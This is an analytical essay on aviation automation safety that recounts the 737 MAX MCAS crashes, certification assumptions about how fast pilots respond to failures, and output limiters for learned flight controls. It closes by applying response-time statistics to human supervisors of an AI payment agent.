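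Faults that depend on timing need a systematic search. Sending the A330's computers pairs of spikes at gaps from 0.1 to 3 seconds, in steps of 0.1, would have tested 30 gaps, including the dangerous 1.2 seconds. Testing each gap with ten spike lengths would take 300 simulated runs, which a computer can do easily. A learned controller with memory has no written 1.2-second rule to guide testers, so they would need to cover more patterns and longer periods.

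Failures with a common cause are the hardest to test for, because the false data can look ordinary. A monitor that flags unfamiliar inputs would not flag an angle of attack of 4.2 degrees, which is implausible only when compared with other measurements. When the stall warning sounded on flight 888T, the nose was 18.6 degrees above the horizon. In still air, a true angle of attack of 4.2 degrees would have meant that the aircraft was climbing at an angle of 14.4 degrees, or about 2,500 feet per minute at 99 knots. A simple written check against the measured vertical speed would have shown that the aircraft was not climbing at that rate.

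Such a check can sit outside a learned controller and work regardless of how the controller was trained, but it needs measurements from a separate source. The faulty unit on Qantas 72 corrupted the aircraft's attitude and angle-of-attack data, so a check that took both from that unit could have been wrong too.

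## The 737 MAX crashes and a control function pilots did not know about

Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people on board. Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed near Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019, killing all 157. Both aircraft were Boeing 737 MAXs, and on both the left angle-of-attack sensor gave a reading far above the true angle. The false readings set off the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), flight control software that lowers the nose by tilting the stabiliser. When the pilots trimmed the nose back up, MCAS lowered it again after five seconds. Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manuals, so the Lion Air crew did not know it existed.

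### A function meant to make the controls heavier

The MAX has larger engines than its predecessor, the 737 NG, and Boeing mounted them higher and farther forward. According to the FAA (2020), this made the control column feel too light in a few situations that airliners rarely enter, such as tight high-speed turns and the approach to a stall. Certification rules require a stronger pull in those situations, so MCAS moved the stabiliser nose-down, which made the pilot pull harder to hold the same attitude. Later tests found that the aircraft's basic stall behaviour met the rules with or without MCAS, although Euronews (2019) and many other news reports called it an anti-stall system.

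MCAS could activate only when a pilot was flying by hand with the flaps fully retracted and the measured angle of attack was above a threshold that depended on Mach number. The MAX has two flight control computers and an angle-of-attack sensor on each side of the nose. Only one computer ran MCAS on each flight, and it used only the sensor on its own side. The left computer ran MCAS on the first flight after power-up, and the two then alternated from flight to flight.

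Boeing also had to disable an existing safeguard. On earlier 737s, pulling back on the column, a pilot's natural response to a falling nose, stops electric nose-down trim. MCAS was supposed to trim nose-down while the pilot pulled, so Boeing bypassed this cutoff whenever MCAS was active, as Indonesia's transport safety committee (KNKT) explains in its *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019).

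### How its authority grew

When Boeing first assessed the hazards of MCAS in late 2012, the function could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees. In March 2016, Boeing extended it to improve the aircraft's handling near a stall at low speed. The stabiliser is less effective at low speed and has to move further, so Boeing raised the low-speed limit to 2.5 degrees, about four times the original figure. The high-speed limit stayed close to the original, at 0.65 degrees.

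The FAA later asked the Joint Authorities Technical Review (JATR), a team from its own staff, NASA and nine foreign authorities, to review the certification. The team's report, *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), described the change as one "from a relatively benign system to a much more aggressive system".

Boeing had rated an unwanted MCAS activation "major" in 2012, based on the high-speed case. It kept that rating because pilots who tried the new low-speed case in a simulator rated it only minor. NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) points out that these simulator tests moved the stabiliser directly instead of feeding the computers a false angle of attack. The test pilots therefore faced none of the other alarms that a failed sensor would set off, and the rating rested on assumptions about how quickly airline pilots would respond. The rating considered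 a single movement to the limit and a movement lasting three seconds, but not repeated activations. A "major" rating allowed MCAS to rely on a single sensor.

### Why 2.5 degrees was not the limit

MCAS moved the stabiliser at 0.27 degrees per second, so a full activation at low speed took a little over nine seconds:

0.27 degrees per second × 9.3 seconds = 2.5 degrees

A pilot could interrupt MCAS at any moment with the electric trim switches on the control wheel, but using the switches also reset it. If the measured angle of attack was still too high five seconds after the pilot released them, MCAS moved the stabiliser again from its current position. A failed sensor can keep reading high whatever the aircraft does, so the cycle could continue indefinitely. Boeing had assumed that pilots would trim all the way back to neutral each time, which would have kept the movements from accumulating.

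Suppose the stabiliser starts at 5.4 on the cockpit's trim scale, where each unit is one degree and 0 is fully nose-down. The pilot responds to each activation by pressing the trim switch for one second, which recovers 0.2 degrees. The first activation takes the trim to 2.9, and the pilot brings it back to 3.1. The second takes it to 0.6, and the pilot brings it back to 0.8. The third reaches 0 after three seconds, about 34 seconds after the first began. If the pilot had never touched the switches, there would have been only one activation.

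With the flaps retracted, the pilots' switches also ran the trim motor at the lower of its two speeds, while MCAS ran it at the higher one. A pilot therefore had to hold the switch for longer than MCAS had run to undo an activation completely.

### The flight that survived

The captain's display on the Lion Air aircraft had shown speed and altitude faults for several days when an engineer in Denpasar replaced the left angle-of-attack sensor on 28 October. The replacement came from another aircraft, and a repair shop had miscalibrated it. A test after installation should have revealed the error, but the engineer did not record the readings. He gave investigators photographs that did not support his account. In the photographs, the clock on the captain's display showed a time before the new sensor had arrived, and the pictures of the test were of a different aircraft.

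The new sensor read about 21 degrees too high. As the aircraft left for Jakarta that evening, the captain's control column began to shake, warning of a stall, and it shook for the whole flight of about 96 minutes. The captain compared the two pilots' displays, decided that his own was wrong and handed control to the first officer. He then confirmed the error against the standby instrument. After the flaps retracted, MCAS trimmed nose-down for ten seconds. A third pilot, travelling in the cockpit's spare seat, told the captain that the aircraft was diving.

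The first officer trimmed the nose up, but MCAS kept lowering it, and he said the column was too heavy to hold back. After three automatic movements, the captain decided that this was a runaway stabiliser, a failure for which pilots memorise a procedure. He used the two cutout switches to disconnect the trim motor. When he turned the motor back on a few minutes later, the nose-down trim returned almost immediately, so he switched the motor off again and the crew trimmed by hand with a wheel beside the thrust levers.

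The FAA concluded from this flight that an average crew with no knowledge of MCAS could identify and handle the problem. One success is weak evidence for that, particularly because this crew had a third pilot who was free to watch the instruments.

The captain flew on to Jakarta because none of his checklists included an instruction to land. In the maintenance log, he reported the mismatched speed and altitude readings and a warning light, but not the shaking column or the runaway trim. Engineers in Jakarta flushed the air pressure system, cleaned an electrical connector and released the aircraft for the next morning's flight.

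### Lion Air 610

The column began shaking again as flight 610 lifted off at about 6:20 in the morning. The pilots saw that their speed and altitude readings disagreed, and the first officer asked air traffic control for both. Two minutes into the flight, the flaps reached their fully retracted position and MCAS trimmed nose-down for ten seconds. The captain then asked for the flaps to be extended again, which soon made MCAS inactive for almost two minutes. The crew had no way of knowing this. They retracted the flaps again without any recorded discussion, and MCAS resumed as soon as the flaps were in.

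Over the next six minutes, MCAS activated more than 20 times. At first the captain countered it well, keeping the trim between about 4.5 and 6.3 units. The first officer was busy with the radio and the checklist for unreliable airspeed, which he had taken some time to find. Then the captain asked him to take over. KNKT does not report that the captain explained how much trimming he had been doing.

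| Seconds after the first officer took control | MCAS runs for | Trim after MCAS (units) | First officer's nose-up trim | His pull on the column (pounds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 8 seconds | 3.4, down from 5.4 | 1 second | – |
| 21 | 3 seconds | 2.9 | 1 second, then 4 more | 65 |
| 33 | 8 seconds | 1.3 | 2 seconds | 82 |
| 49 | 4 seconds | 0.3 | 2 seconds | 93 |
| 59 | Until the recording ends | – | None | – |

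Certification rules limit a short pull with both hands to 75 pounds. The first officer twice said the aircraft was flying down. The captain, who was talking to air traffic control, replied that it was OK. By the fourth activation in the table, the aircraft was descending at more than 10,000 feet per minute.

### Ethiopian 302

On 7 November 2018, the FAA ordered airlines to adopt a revised runaway stabiliser procedure for the MAX. Boeing also sent operators information about MCAS. So when flight 302 took off four months later, its airline had information that the two Lion Air crews had lacked.

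Shortly after lift-off, the left angle-of-attack reading jumped to 74.5 degrees, 59.2 degrees above the right one. The captain's column began to shake, and his speed and altitude readings fell below the first officer's. Once the flaps had retracted, MCAS trimmed nose-down for nine seconds, and the captain reversed part of this movement. Five seconds after he released the trim switches, MCAS activated again, and he reversed all of the second movement. But some of the first remained, so the aircraft was still out of trim when the crew moved the cutout switches.

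That stopped MCAS, but it also disconnected the pilots' electric trim. They could now move the stabiliser only with the hand wheel and had to keep pulling on the column to stay level. The engines were still near take-off thrust, and the aircraft was accelerating.

Speed makes the trim wheel harder to turn because the force of the air on the tail grows roughly with the square of airspeed. At 340 knots, close to the MAX's maximum operating speed, that force is about 1.85 times as great as at 250 knots. Pulling on the column makes the wheel even harder to turn, because it deflects the elevator and loads the stabiliser's screw mechanism against the direction the pilots need to turn it. They can relieve this load by letting the nose drop for a moment, but the aircraft then loses height, and flight 302 had little to spare.

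About 32 seconds before impact, the flight recorder registered two very short nose-up inputs from the electric switches, which means the trim motor was connected again. The pilots had probably reconnected it because they could not trim by hand. Five seconds after the inputs, MCAS activated again and the nose went down.

The FAA later required Boeing to measure the forces on the wheel and to test, on a mock-up, how hard pilots could turn it. The system met the rules up to maximum operating speed. The revised checklist still includes a note that slowing down makes the wheel easier to turn.

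### An alert tied to an optional extra

Boeing intended every MAX to warn its pilots with the message AOA DISAGREE when the two angle-of-attack sensors' readings differed by more than 10 degrees for more than 10 seconds. But the display software activated this alert only on aircraft with an optional angle-of-attack gauge. About 20 percent of airlines had bought the gauge, but Lion Air had not.

Boeing discovered the mistake in 2017, within months of the first deliveries. It decided that the missing alert did not affect safety and planned to correct the mistake in a 2020 software update. After the Lion Air crash, a company safety review board reached the same conclusion, but Boeing moved the correction to an earlier date.

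Boeing's position had some basis, since the checklist for the alert required no action from pilots. The crew of flight 610 would not have learned about MCAS from the alert either. But it might have directed the engineers who inspected the aircraft the night before the flight to the sensor. The captain's log entry did not mention the angle of attack.

### What pilots and regulators knew

Boeing had a commercial reason to keep the differences between the MAX and the NG small, because airlines could then transfer their pilots without simulator training. In a January 2021 settlement with US prosecutors, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had misled the FAA group responsible for MAX training requirements. The group believed MCAS operated only in rare high-speed manoeuvres, and deleted it from its report on pilot training. The manuals and training material for US airlines also omitted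 MCAS. A jury acquitted one of the two pilots of fraud in 2022, and prosecutors did not charge the other. In a 2020 report on the MAX, the US House transportation committee accused Boeing of concealing information from the FAA, its customers and pilots.

Deception was only part of the reason other FAA specialists missed the growth of MCAS. The FAA lets Boeing appoint its own employees to do much of the certification work on the agency's behalf. In an order that KNKT quotes, the FAA acknowledges that heavy workloads limit its staff to "a small fraction of the whole". Early in a project, they have to use the manufacturer's descriptions to choose what to examine. They were unlikely to look again in 2016 at a function described as small in 2012 unless somebody told the right people that it had changed. JATR asked whether poor communication had contributed to this failure, and recommended finding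 out whether the delegation system had become too bureaucratic for engineers to talk freely.

The MAX was also legally a modified version of an aircraft that the FAA first approved in 1967. The manufacturer of a modified aircraft has to reassess the parts it changes and those the changes affect. The team found that Boeing and the FAA had followed this process, but that it dealt poorly with the combined effect of many changes and with how pilots would experience them. Some regulators outside the United States heard about MCAS, including Indonesian officials, who discussed it with Boeing in April 2017 during a ten-day review of the whole aircraft.

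### Disputes over the crews and the sensor

Indonesia's investigators attributed the crash of flight 610 to the design of the aircraft, inadequate training and maintenance. In a passage quoted by Malaysiakini, they wrote that Boeing's design and the certification of MCAS did not adequately account for how likely pilots were to lose control. They also published the crew's training records. Instructors had noted in 2016 that the first officer had difficulty flying the aircraft by hand, and in 2017 that he misunderstood the basic principle of stall recovery. The captain's record included a remark that his coordination with colleagues needed to improve.

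Investigators publicly disagreed about why the sensor failed on the Ethiopian flight. Ethiopia's final report, issued in December 2022, blamed "production quality defects". The NTSB said that an object, most likely a bird, had hit the sensor and broken off its vane, and that the Ethiopian report left out the evidence for this. According to WTOP's *US officials criticize Ethiopian report on Boeing Max crash* (2022), Ethiopian officials said they had found no sign of a bird strike. The BEA, the French investigation agency, also attributed the failure to a bird strike. This makes a bird strike the better-supported explanation, because the NTSB's view alone might be discounted as favouring an American manufacturer.

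The agencies also disagreed about the pilots. The NTSB said that Ethiopian Airlines had not trained its crews to respond when the nose pitched down unexpectedly. It called the Ethiopian finding about missing MCAS documentation misleading, because Boeing had told every MAX operator about MCAS four months before the crash. Aviation Week's *Ethiopian-Led 737 MAX Probe Ignores Human Factors Issues* reports that some participants in the investigation thought the crew's performance had played a greater role than the design. AviationPros' *Final Report on Boeing 737 Max Crash Sparks Dispute Over Pilot Error* quotes the former NTSB investigator Jeff Guzzetti, who accepted Boeing's responsibility but called the Ethiopian report "deeply flawed". Javier de Luis, an aerospace professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology whose sister died on flight 302, was distressed by the accounts that disputed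 the Ethiopian report.

Better flying could probably have saved both aircraft. The crew on 28 October disconnected the trim motor in time, and slowing down would have made the trim wheel on flight 302 easier to turn. But a repair shop corrupted one aircraft's data and a bird probably corrupted the other's, and a flight control function has to tolerate such ordinary hazards. The FAA therefore required Boeing to ensure that safe flight after any foreseeable stabiliser failure would not depend on how quickly the crew carried out a procedure.

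### The redesign

The FAA grounded the MAX on 13 March 2019 and cleared it to fly again on 18 November 2020. Boeing kept MCAS because the aircraft still needed it to meet the rules on control forces, but changed how the system worked.

| | Original MCAS | Redesigned MCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor data | One sensor | Both sensors; MCAS switches off for the rest of the flight if they stay more than 5.5 degrees apart |
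| After the pilot trims | Can make a full new movement five seconds later | May use only what is left of the original movement |
| Activations while the angle of attack stays high | No limit | One |
| Total stabiliser movement | As far as the stabiliser can go | Stops while the pilots can still hold the aircraft level with the column alone |

Two sensors are enough for MCAS because the computer can switch it off if their readings differ. The only effect is that the controls then feel somewhat lighter in situations pilots rarely enter.

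MCAS can still run on one sensor, but only when the computer detects a failure in the other sensor's electrical circuit. A second failure on the same flight could then trigger MCAS falsely, but MCAS would make only one movement.

The last row of the table is a limit that does not depend on the sensor comparison. The computer records the stabiliser's position when MCAS first activates and measures how far the stabiliser has moved since then. If the movement reaches the limit, MCAS and the related speed trim function switch off for the rest of the flight. Boeing says pilots can always override this maximum movement with the control column. The FAA does not expect the aircraft to reach the limit, given the other changes, but required it as an extra safeguard.

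The review also found that a very unlikely fault in a flight control computer, not seen in either crash, could move the stabiliser and require a quick response from the pilots. Each computer now checks the other's trim commands and can block them once they have disagreed with its own calculation for a total of one second. Boeing made the AOA DISAGREE alert work on every MAX, and the FAA required pilots to train on MCAS before flying the aircraft again.

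### A duty to disclose

In December 2020, Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. It requires an airliner manufacturer to tell the FAA about any system that, without a command from the crew, operates a safety-critical control or changes the aircraft's flight path or airspeed. The manufacturer must describe how the system works, what it is for and how it can fail, and supply a safety assessment. It must also disclose any handling quality that would break the rules without software to correct it, which is exactly the problem MCAS addressed. Flight manuals must describe such systems and what to do when they fail.

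As the design changes, a manufacturer must report anything that would "materially alter" what it has already submitted. The FAA's March 2026 notice, *Submittal and Disclosure of Safety Critical Information by Applicants*, interprets this as any change that could affect a certification assumption, a demonstration of compliance or the FAA's level of involvement. The increase from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees would probably have qualified on all three grounds. The law also requires the FAA to set milestones during certification for checking whether a changed system has become novel or unusual.

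The duty Congress created covers new and amended type certificates but not supplemental ones, which companies other than the original manufacturer use to add equipment to existing aircraft. This gap matters for learned automation because the duty would not apply to a start-up that fitted a learned function to an airliner this way. In March 2026 the FAA was still writing the binding rule, and the notice gives only guidance until the rule is issued.

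### Limiting a learned function from outside

Engineers could limit a neural network's commands, as they did with the redesigned MCAS, even if they could not explain the network's decisions. If a network controlled the stabiliser trim, a short conventional program between it and the trim motor could block any command that would move the stabiliser too far or too fast. The program would also need a rule for when the network's movement allowance resets. The original MCAS had a maximum movement and a fixed speed, but its allowance reset every time the pilots used the trim switches.

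The limiter should measure the stabiliser's actual position instead of adding up commands, because the original MCAS moved the stabiliser a set distance from wherever it was. The limiter should also run on hardware that a fault in the network's computer cannot disable.

With such a limiter in place, engineers can assess the hazard without predicting what the network will do. They assume it sends the most harmful sequence of commands the limiter permits, including rapid reversals, and repeats it whenever its allowance resets. Ordinary airline pilots then face that sequence in a simulator, along with the alarms the underlying fault would cause. If they can keep control using the column alone, the engineers can rate this worst case. However, under EASA's 2024 concept paper, this would not lower the network's own assurance level.

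Setting the limit is harder when the aircraft's response changes with speed. MCAS needed to move the stabilizer 2.5 degrees at low speed but only 0.65 degrees at high speed. If a limiter varied its limit with airspeed in the same way, a blocked probe that made the airspeed read much too low could cause it to allow almost four times the intended movement. The limiter would need to check the airspeed against another source and use the smaller limit when the two disagree. The network might then be unable to move the stabilizer enough at low speed, which is acceptable only if the aircraft is safe without it.

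That condition rules out some of the most ambitious uses. A network that lands the aircraft or steers it away from a collision needs enough authority to cause a crash, so limiting its output cannot make every error harmless. A limit also cannot help when the dangerous error is a failure to act.

With the limiter, manufacturers could also tell pilots which control the network moves, how far and how fast it can move it, when its allowance resets and how to switch it off, even if they cannot say exactly when it will act. If they later raise a limit, they should repeat the hazard assessment and inform everyone who relied on the old figure, including the people who write the training. They should also disclose any retraining that makes the function act more often, even within the same limits, because pilots would then encounter it in situations they had not been prepared for.

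## The certification assumption that pilots respond within seconds

Boeing based its original safety rating for MCAS on the assumption that pilots would respond to an unwanted activation in about four seconds. The figure came from FAA flight-test guidance written for a different purpose. According to the NTSB, the first activation lasted nine or ten seconds on both accident flights and on the Lion Air flight the evening before the first crash. Using the trim switches would have interrupted it, so no pilot had used them by then.

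### Why test pilots wait

Test pilots know in advance which autopilot failure they will face and how to correct it. The FAA therefore tells them to let the failure develop before they recover, so that the aircraft strays about as far as it would with an unprepared pilot. The delay consists of recognition time, from the failure until the pilot notices it, and reaction time, from then until the pilot begins to correct it. *Boeing 737 MAX Related Reports & Recommendations* (2023), by human factors specialists at the General Aviation Manufacturers Association, gives the FAA's figures as at least one second for recognition and between one and three seconds for reaction, depending on the phase of flight.

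The three-second reaction time goes back at least to FAA guidance from 1968. JATR, the international team that reviewed the MAX's certification, pointed out that crews then monitored the autopilot constantly. Crews today may watch less closely because autopilots have become more reliable. According to the guidance, recognition time depends on the failure, but manufacturers have to justify the figure they use only if it is shorter than one second.

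A separate rule on out-of-trim flight also uses three seconds. The manufacturer must show that pilots can still control the aircraft after the trim has moved in the wrong direction for that long. Boeing used the speed of the pilots' electric trim with the flaps retracted, 0.2 degrees per second, and so tested the MAX with the stabiliser 0.6 degrees out of position. At MCAS's speed of 0.27 degrees per second, three seconds would have produced 0.81 degrees, and a full low-speed activation produced 2.5 degrees.

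### From test delay to design assumption

JATR found that manufacturers seemed to treat these test delays as a forecast that an airline pilot would respond correctly within four seconds. In that time, MCAS could move the stabiliser only a little over one degree:

0.27 degrees per second × 4 seconds = 1.08 degrees

Boeing did not expect pilots to have trouble overcoming that. But the guidance was for pilots who knew what was about to happen, and airline pilots would not know.

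The NTSB lists four broader assumptions that Boeing used for flight controls on all its models. Boeing assumed that pilots would readily recognise an uncommanded movement and counter it with the normal controls, and that this would take no exceptional skill or strength. It also assumed that they would immediately trim away any extra force on the column, and that they would follow the procedures they had memorised. All four assumptions were consistent with FAA rules and guidance. The FAA's flight-test guide stated that the extra forces after a failure were "not considered to exist for any significant duration", because pilots would trim them away.

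From these assumptions, Boeing concluded that pilots would notice an unwanted MCAS movement, return to level flight with the column or the trim, and treat any continuing movement as a runaway stabiliser. It therefore rated the failure "major". Boeing left the other alarms from a failed sensor out of its simulator tests because it wanted to study the response to MCAS regardless of what had set it off. The only signs the test pilots had were the turning trim wheel, the dropping nose and the heavier column. Boeing had not identified MCAS as needing assessment under the rule on equipment used by the crew, and JATR found that nobody had designed a human factors test for it.

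Boeing already had evidence that pilots could take longer to respond. According to the US House transportation committee's 2020 report on the MAX, a Boeing test pilot in a 2012 simulator session took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted MCAS activation and judged the result catastrophic. One case cannot show how common slow responses are, but it was a good reason to test more pilots, because even a test pilot had responded slowly at a time when MCAS could move the stabiliser by only 0.6 degrees.

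On Ethiopian 302, the captain first used the trim switches about 12 seconds after MCAS began to move the stabiliser. By then, the stabiliser had moved roughly 2.4 degrees. A late response makes recovery harder for a crew that then disconnects the trim motor, because turning the trim wheel by hand takes more force the further the aircraft is out of trim.

### How long pilots take

JATR could not find any study that supported the FAA's figures. It did find three FAA reports in which general aviation pilots took many seconds, and sometimes many minutes, to recognise and respond to malfunctions, but those pilots are a poor guide to airline crews. The experiment by Casner, Geven and Williams with Boeing 747 pilots is more relevant. JATR noted that even when the 747 pilots expected an event, they took substantially longer than the guidance allows.

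*Human Factors Information and Processes* (Cardosi, Yahoodik and Lennertz, 2024), written for the FAA, reviews the published evidence. In simulator studies from the early 1980s, pilots took two or three seconds to detect an urgent alert, five or six to decide what to do and one or two to begin acting. The researchers concluded that designers should allow 8 to 11 seconds. So when Boeing designed MCAS, there had been evidence for three decades that pilots needed at least twice as long as the company assumed.

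*Test Pilot and Airline Pilot Differences in Facing Unexpected Events* (Zheng, Lu and colleagues, 2023) compared eight test pilots with eight airline captains in an Airbus A320 simulator. The table combines these results with others from the review by Cardosi and colleagues.

| Situation | Response time | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Collision alert telling the pilot to climb or descend | 1 to 7 seconds | Cardosi and colleagues |
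| Wind shear warning | Average of 4.0 seconds for test pilots, 4.1 for airline pilots | Zheng and colleagues |
| Alert for a jammed stabiliser | Average of 5.5 seconds for test pilots, 4.9 for airline pilots | Zheng and colleagues |
| Autopilot unexpectedly levels off during a descent | Average of 18 seconds for the 7 pilots out of 16 who responded correctly | Cardosi and colleagues |
| Unreliable airspeed, which pilots had to identify themselves | Average of 23.4 seconds for test pilots, 42.6 for airline pilots | Zheng and colleagues |

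Four seconds is therefore a reasonable average when an alert identifies the problem and the pilot has practised the response. It is far too short when pilots have to work out what is wrong, which was also the only case where test pilots responded significantly faster than airline pilots. The comparison is rough because the groups were small and Zheng and colleagues timed the unreliable airspeed case until the pilot had levelled the aircraft, which takes longer than pushing a lever or pressing a switch. But a manufacturer that relied on test pilots would have underestimated airline pilots' average by 19 seconds in this case, and would not have noticed a problem in the other two.

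Pilots also respond faster when they have notice. In a later trial of the collision alert, pilots received a preliminary warning 40 seconds beforehand, and their average response time fell below two seconds. A machine-learning system that gives a wrong output without detecting the error provides neither a preliminary warning nor an alert. Engineers assessing such a system should start from the figures for unreliable airspeed.

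### What an average leaves out

A correct average is still not enough to design for. Response times cannot fall below zero, but a few can be very long, so analysts often describe them with a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithms of the times follow a bell curve. Suppose that the median response time is 4 seconds and the standard deviation of the logarithm is 0.6. Half of crews then take longer than 4 seconds. The 95th percentile, the time within which 95 percent of crews respond, is 1.645 standard deviations above the median on the logarithmic scale:

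4 × e^(1.645 × 0.6) = 10.7 seconds

The next table shows how far MCAS would have moved the stabiliser at low speed before crews with these response times intervened.

| Share of crews that have responded | Time (seconds) | Stabiliser movement (degrees) |
|---|---|---|
| 50 percent | 4.0 | 1.1 |
| 80 percent | 6.6 | 1.8 |
| 92 percent | 9.3 | 2.5, the full movement |
| 95 percent | 10.7 | 2.5 |
| 99 percent | 16.2 | 2.5 |

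About 8 percent of crews would not respond until MCAS had finished its full movement.

Slow responses can also make a severity rating too low. Suppose that a fault occurs once in 100,000 flight hours, the limit for a failure rated "major", and destroys the aircraft if the crew takes longer than 10.7 seconds to respond. Five percent of crews are too slow, so the fault would cause a crash about once in 2 million hours. That is 500 times the limit for a catastrophic failure, which is once in a billion hours.

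These results depend heavily on the assumed spread. The airline pilots in Zheng's experiment varied much less than this in their responses to the wind shear warning. With their spread, the 95th percentile would be a little over 5 seconds. But they knew they were in an experiment, and they all worked for the same airline. Crews around the world who face an unexpected fault probably vary more, though how much more is unknown.

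### Adding the engines and the aircraft

After Asiana 214, the NTSB asked for an alert that would warn crews of low airspeed in time to recover. Haworth, Feary and Mumaw wrote *Response Timing* at NASA's Ames Research Center for the group drafting the requirement. The paper proposes a way to decide how early the alert should sound. It recommends using the 95th percentile of measured crew response times, since many crews take longer than the average. It also questions the fixed response delays in FAA guidance, some of which may date from aircraft that pilots flew mostly by hand.

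The crew's response is only one of four delays in the method, labeled t1 to t4. The values below are illustrative, except for the crew's time, which comes from the lognormal example.

| Delay | What it covers | Example (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| t1 | The system generates the alert | 1 |
| t2 | The crew recognises it and completes every action | 10.7 |
| t3 | The engines and other equipment respond | 8 |
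| t4 | The aircraft stops sinking and regains a safe speed | 3 |
| Total | | 22.7 |

An aircraft on a normal approach descends at about 700 feet per minute, so in this example the alert would have to sound at 265 feet or higher. If the designers used the median crew time of 4 seconds instead, the total would be 16 seconds and the height about 190 feet. On flight 214, the low-speed alert sounded at 124 feet. The instructor pushed the thrust levers forward about four seconds later, which was too late to prevent the crash. Boeing went on to assume that pilots would respond to MCAS in about the same time.

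Adding all four delays can overstate the total because many overlap. For example, the engines can accelerate while the crew is still retracting the flaps. Designers therefore need to find the longest sequence of steps that must happen one after another. But one propulsion expert told Haworth and colleagues that a large engine could take more than 30 seconds to reach full thrust.

Designers then compare the total with the time available before recovery becomes impossible. If the total is longer, Haworth and colleagues treat the alert as no better than no alert. Designers would then need an earlier warning, perhaps of an unstable approach, or an automatic response.

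Their recommended method leaves out responses in which the crew took a wrong action or none. This makes sense for finding the minimum time a correct response needs, but it hides crews who would not have responded correctly however much time they had. In the experiment with the autopilot that levelled off, the 18-second average similarly leaves out the nine pilots who did not respond correctly. Designers should report the share of crews who did not respond correctly alongside the percentile.

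### Recommendations and a law without a start date

In September 2019, the NTSB made five recommendations to the FAA about assumed pilot responses:

- Require Boeing to recheck the MAX safety assessments that assumed an immediate, correct response, taking into account every alert the fault could set off, and to change the design, procedures or training where necessary (A-19-10).
- Require the same for all other airliners certified in the United States (A-19-11).
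- Tell foreign regulators about the problem and encourage them to check their own processes (A-19-12).
- Develop methods for testing assumptions about how pilots recognise and respond to serious failures (A-19-13).
- Write those methods into the regulations and guidance, and re-examine the assumptions already there (A-19-14).

JATR published its own recommendations the following month. It wanted manufacturers to justify a response time for each failure, and it wanted test pilots to wait that long before responding, instead of using a standard time. In 2002, a joint study by the FAA and industry had already found no method for estimating how likely crews were to make errors with a particular design.

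Congress addressed this assumption in the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020, the relevant passages of which GAMA reprints. Before approving a new or modified airliner, the FAA must be satisfied that the manufacturer has made "realistic assumptions" about how long pilots take to respond when something goes wrong. The manufacturer must base these assumptions on test data, analysis or another technical method, and take account of the scientific consensus. The requirement covers aircraft with 30 or more passenger seats and their cargo versions.

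But this requirement takes effect only on the day after the FAA issues certain other regulations. The FAA is to issue those regulations after an expert review of pilot response assumptions, and it has to issue only the ones it considers necessary for safety. Congress set a deadline for starting the review but not for issuing the regulations, so the manufacturer's duty could never take effect. Under a separate section, the FAA must write rules that require manufacturers of modified airliners to consider realistic response times in their safety assessments.

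The FAA had apparently not issued a rule on pilot response time by late 2026. The only final rule in its *Recently Published Rulemaking Documents* (2026), a list updated on 15 September, concerns cockpit voice recorders. In June, the agency proposed a broad update of its certification standards for airliners. AVweb's *FAA Proposes Part 25 Certification Updates* describes the proposal as a way to turn frequently issued exemptions and special conditions into permanent rules. The FAA's summary of the proposal does not mention pilot response time. In August, the agency gave the public more time to comment.

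### Measuring the response

While the rule is missing, industry specialists have begun to outline methods. In 2023, GAMA noted that manufacturers had no guidance on how to test the assumptions about crews in their hazard assessments. It recommended that industry develop methods for recording and checking those assumptions, demonstrating realistic response times, and choosing representative pilots. Manufacturers could still start from a standard response time, but they would have to validate it for the specific failure, accounting for surprise and the effects of other cockpit systems. The recommendations do not yet provide these methods.

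The number of crews in a test matters as much as its realism. Cardosi and colleagues report that the FAA's tests for setting pilot training requirements usually involve only two or three crews besides the agency's own pilots. If three crews all respond to a failure in time, the true success rate could still be as low as 37 percent, at a 95 percent confidence level. To show with the same confidence that at least 95 percent of crews would respond in time, a manufacturer would need 59 crews in a row to do so.

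There is also disagreement about which pilots should take part in the tests. The 2020 act requires manufacturers to use airline pilots of varying experience in operational evaluations, including pilots from foreign airlines. FAA staff interviewed by Cardosi and colleagues welcomed airline pilots, but several warned that foreign pilots would make the results harder to interpret because the FAA does not control their training. Foreign pilots' performance would probably vary more. But tests should measure this variation too, because manufacturers sell airliners to foreign airlines and both MAX crashes involved such airlines.

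Cardosi and colleagues consider simulator results a "best case" and concluded that the published data were insufficient to check manufacturers' assumptions. Manufacturers rarely publish their own data. Records from airline flights could fill some of the gap. MITRE, an American research organisation, has demonstrated a way to measure crews' responses on real flights. According to its article on the project, cockpit design and pilot training currently rest on "estimates or rules of thumb", which Valerie Gawron, a human factors specialist at MITRE, calls "less than optimal".

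Cardosi and colleagues also oppose assigning probabilities to pilot errors the way engineers do for component failures, because people vary too much with training, fatigue and circumstances. This is a fair objection to a precise figure. But a manufacturer that assumes every crew will respond within four seconds has in effect assigned late responses a probability of zero, which is much harder to defend than a rough estimate.

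### When the human does not respond

*The Need to Update Design and Certification Performance Standards for Operator Intervention* (Sherry and Bashatah, 2025) extends the problem to autonomous systems in general, including cars, whose operators increasingly act as "interveners". UN Regulation No. 157, which came into force in 2021, covers cars that steer and control their own speed in a motorway lane. When such a car alerts the driver to take over, it must keep driving itself. If the driver does not respond, the car slows to a stop, but it may not start slowing until at least 10 seconds after the alert began, except after a severe failure.

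Ten seconds is two and a half times Boeing's figure, but the two are not directly comparable because a car driver may have stopped watching the road. The more important difference is that the regulation specifies what happens if the driver never responds. With the original MCAS, a slow response let the stabiliser move further. An airliner cannot stop in its lane as a car can, but its designers can limit how much harm a fault does before anyone intervenes, as Boeing did when it redesigned MCAS.

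The same reasoning applies when an AI safety case (a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use) counts human intervention as a safeguard. Suppose an AI agent makes 20 payments a minute and a supervisor can stop it. If the supervisor's median response time to a fault is 3 minutes, the developers might expect about 60 wrong payments. With the same spread as in the pilot example, the 95th percentile is about 8 minutes, or 160 wrong payments. If the bank then needs 5 minutes to block the account, the total rises to 260.

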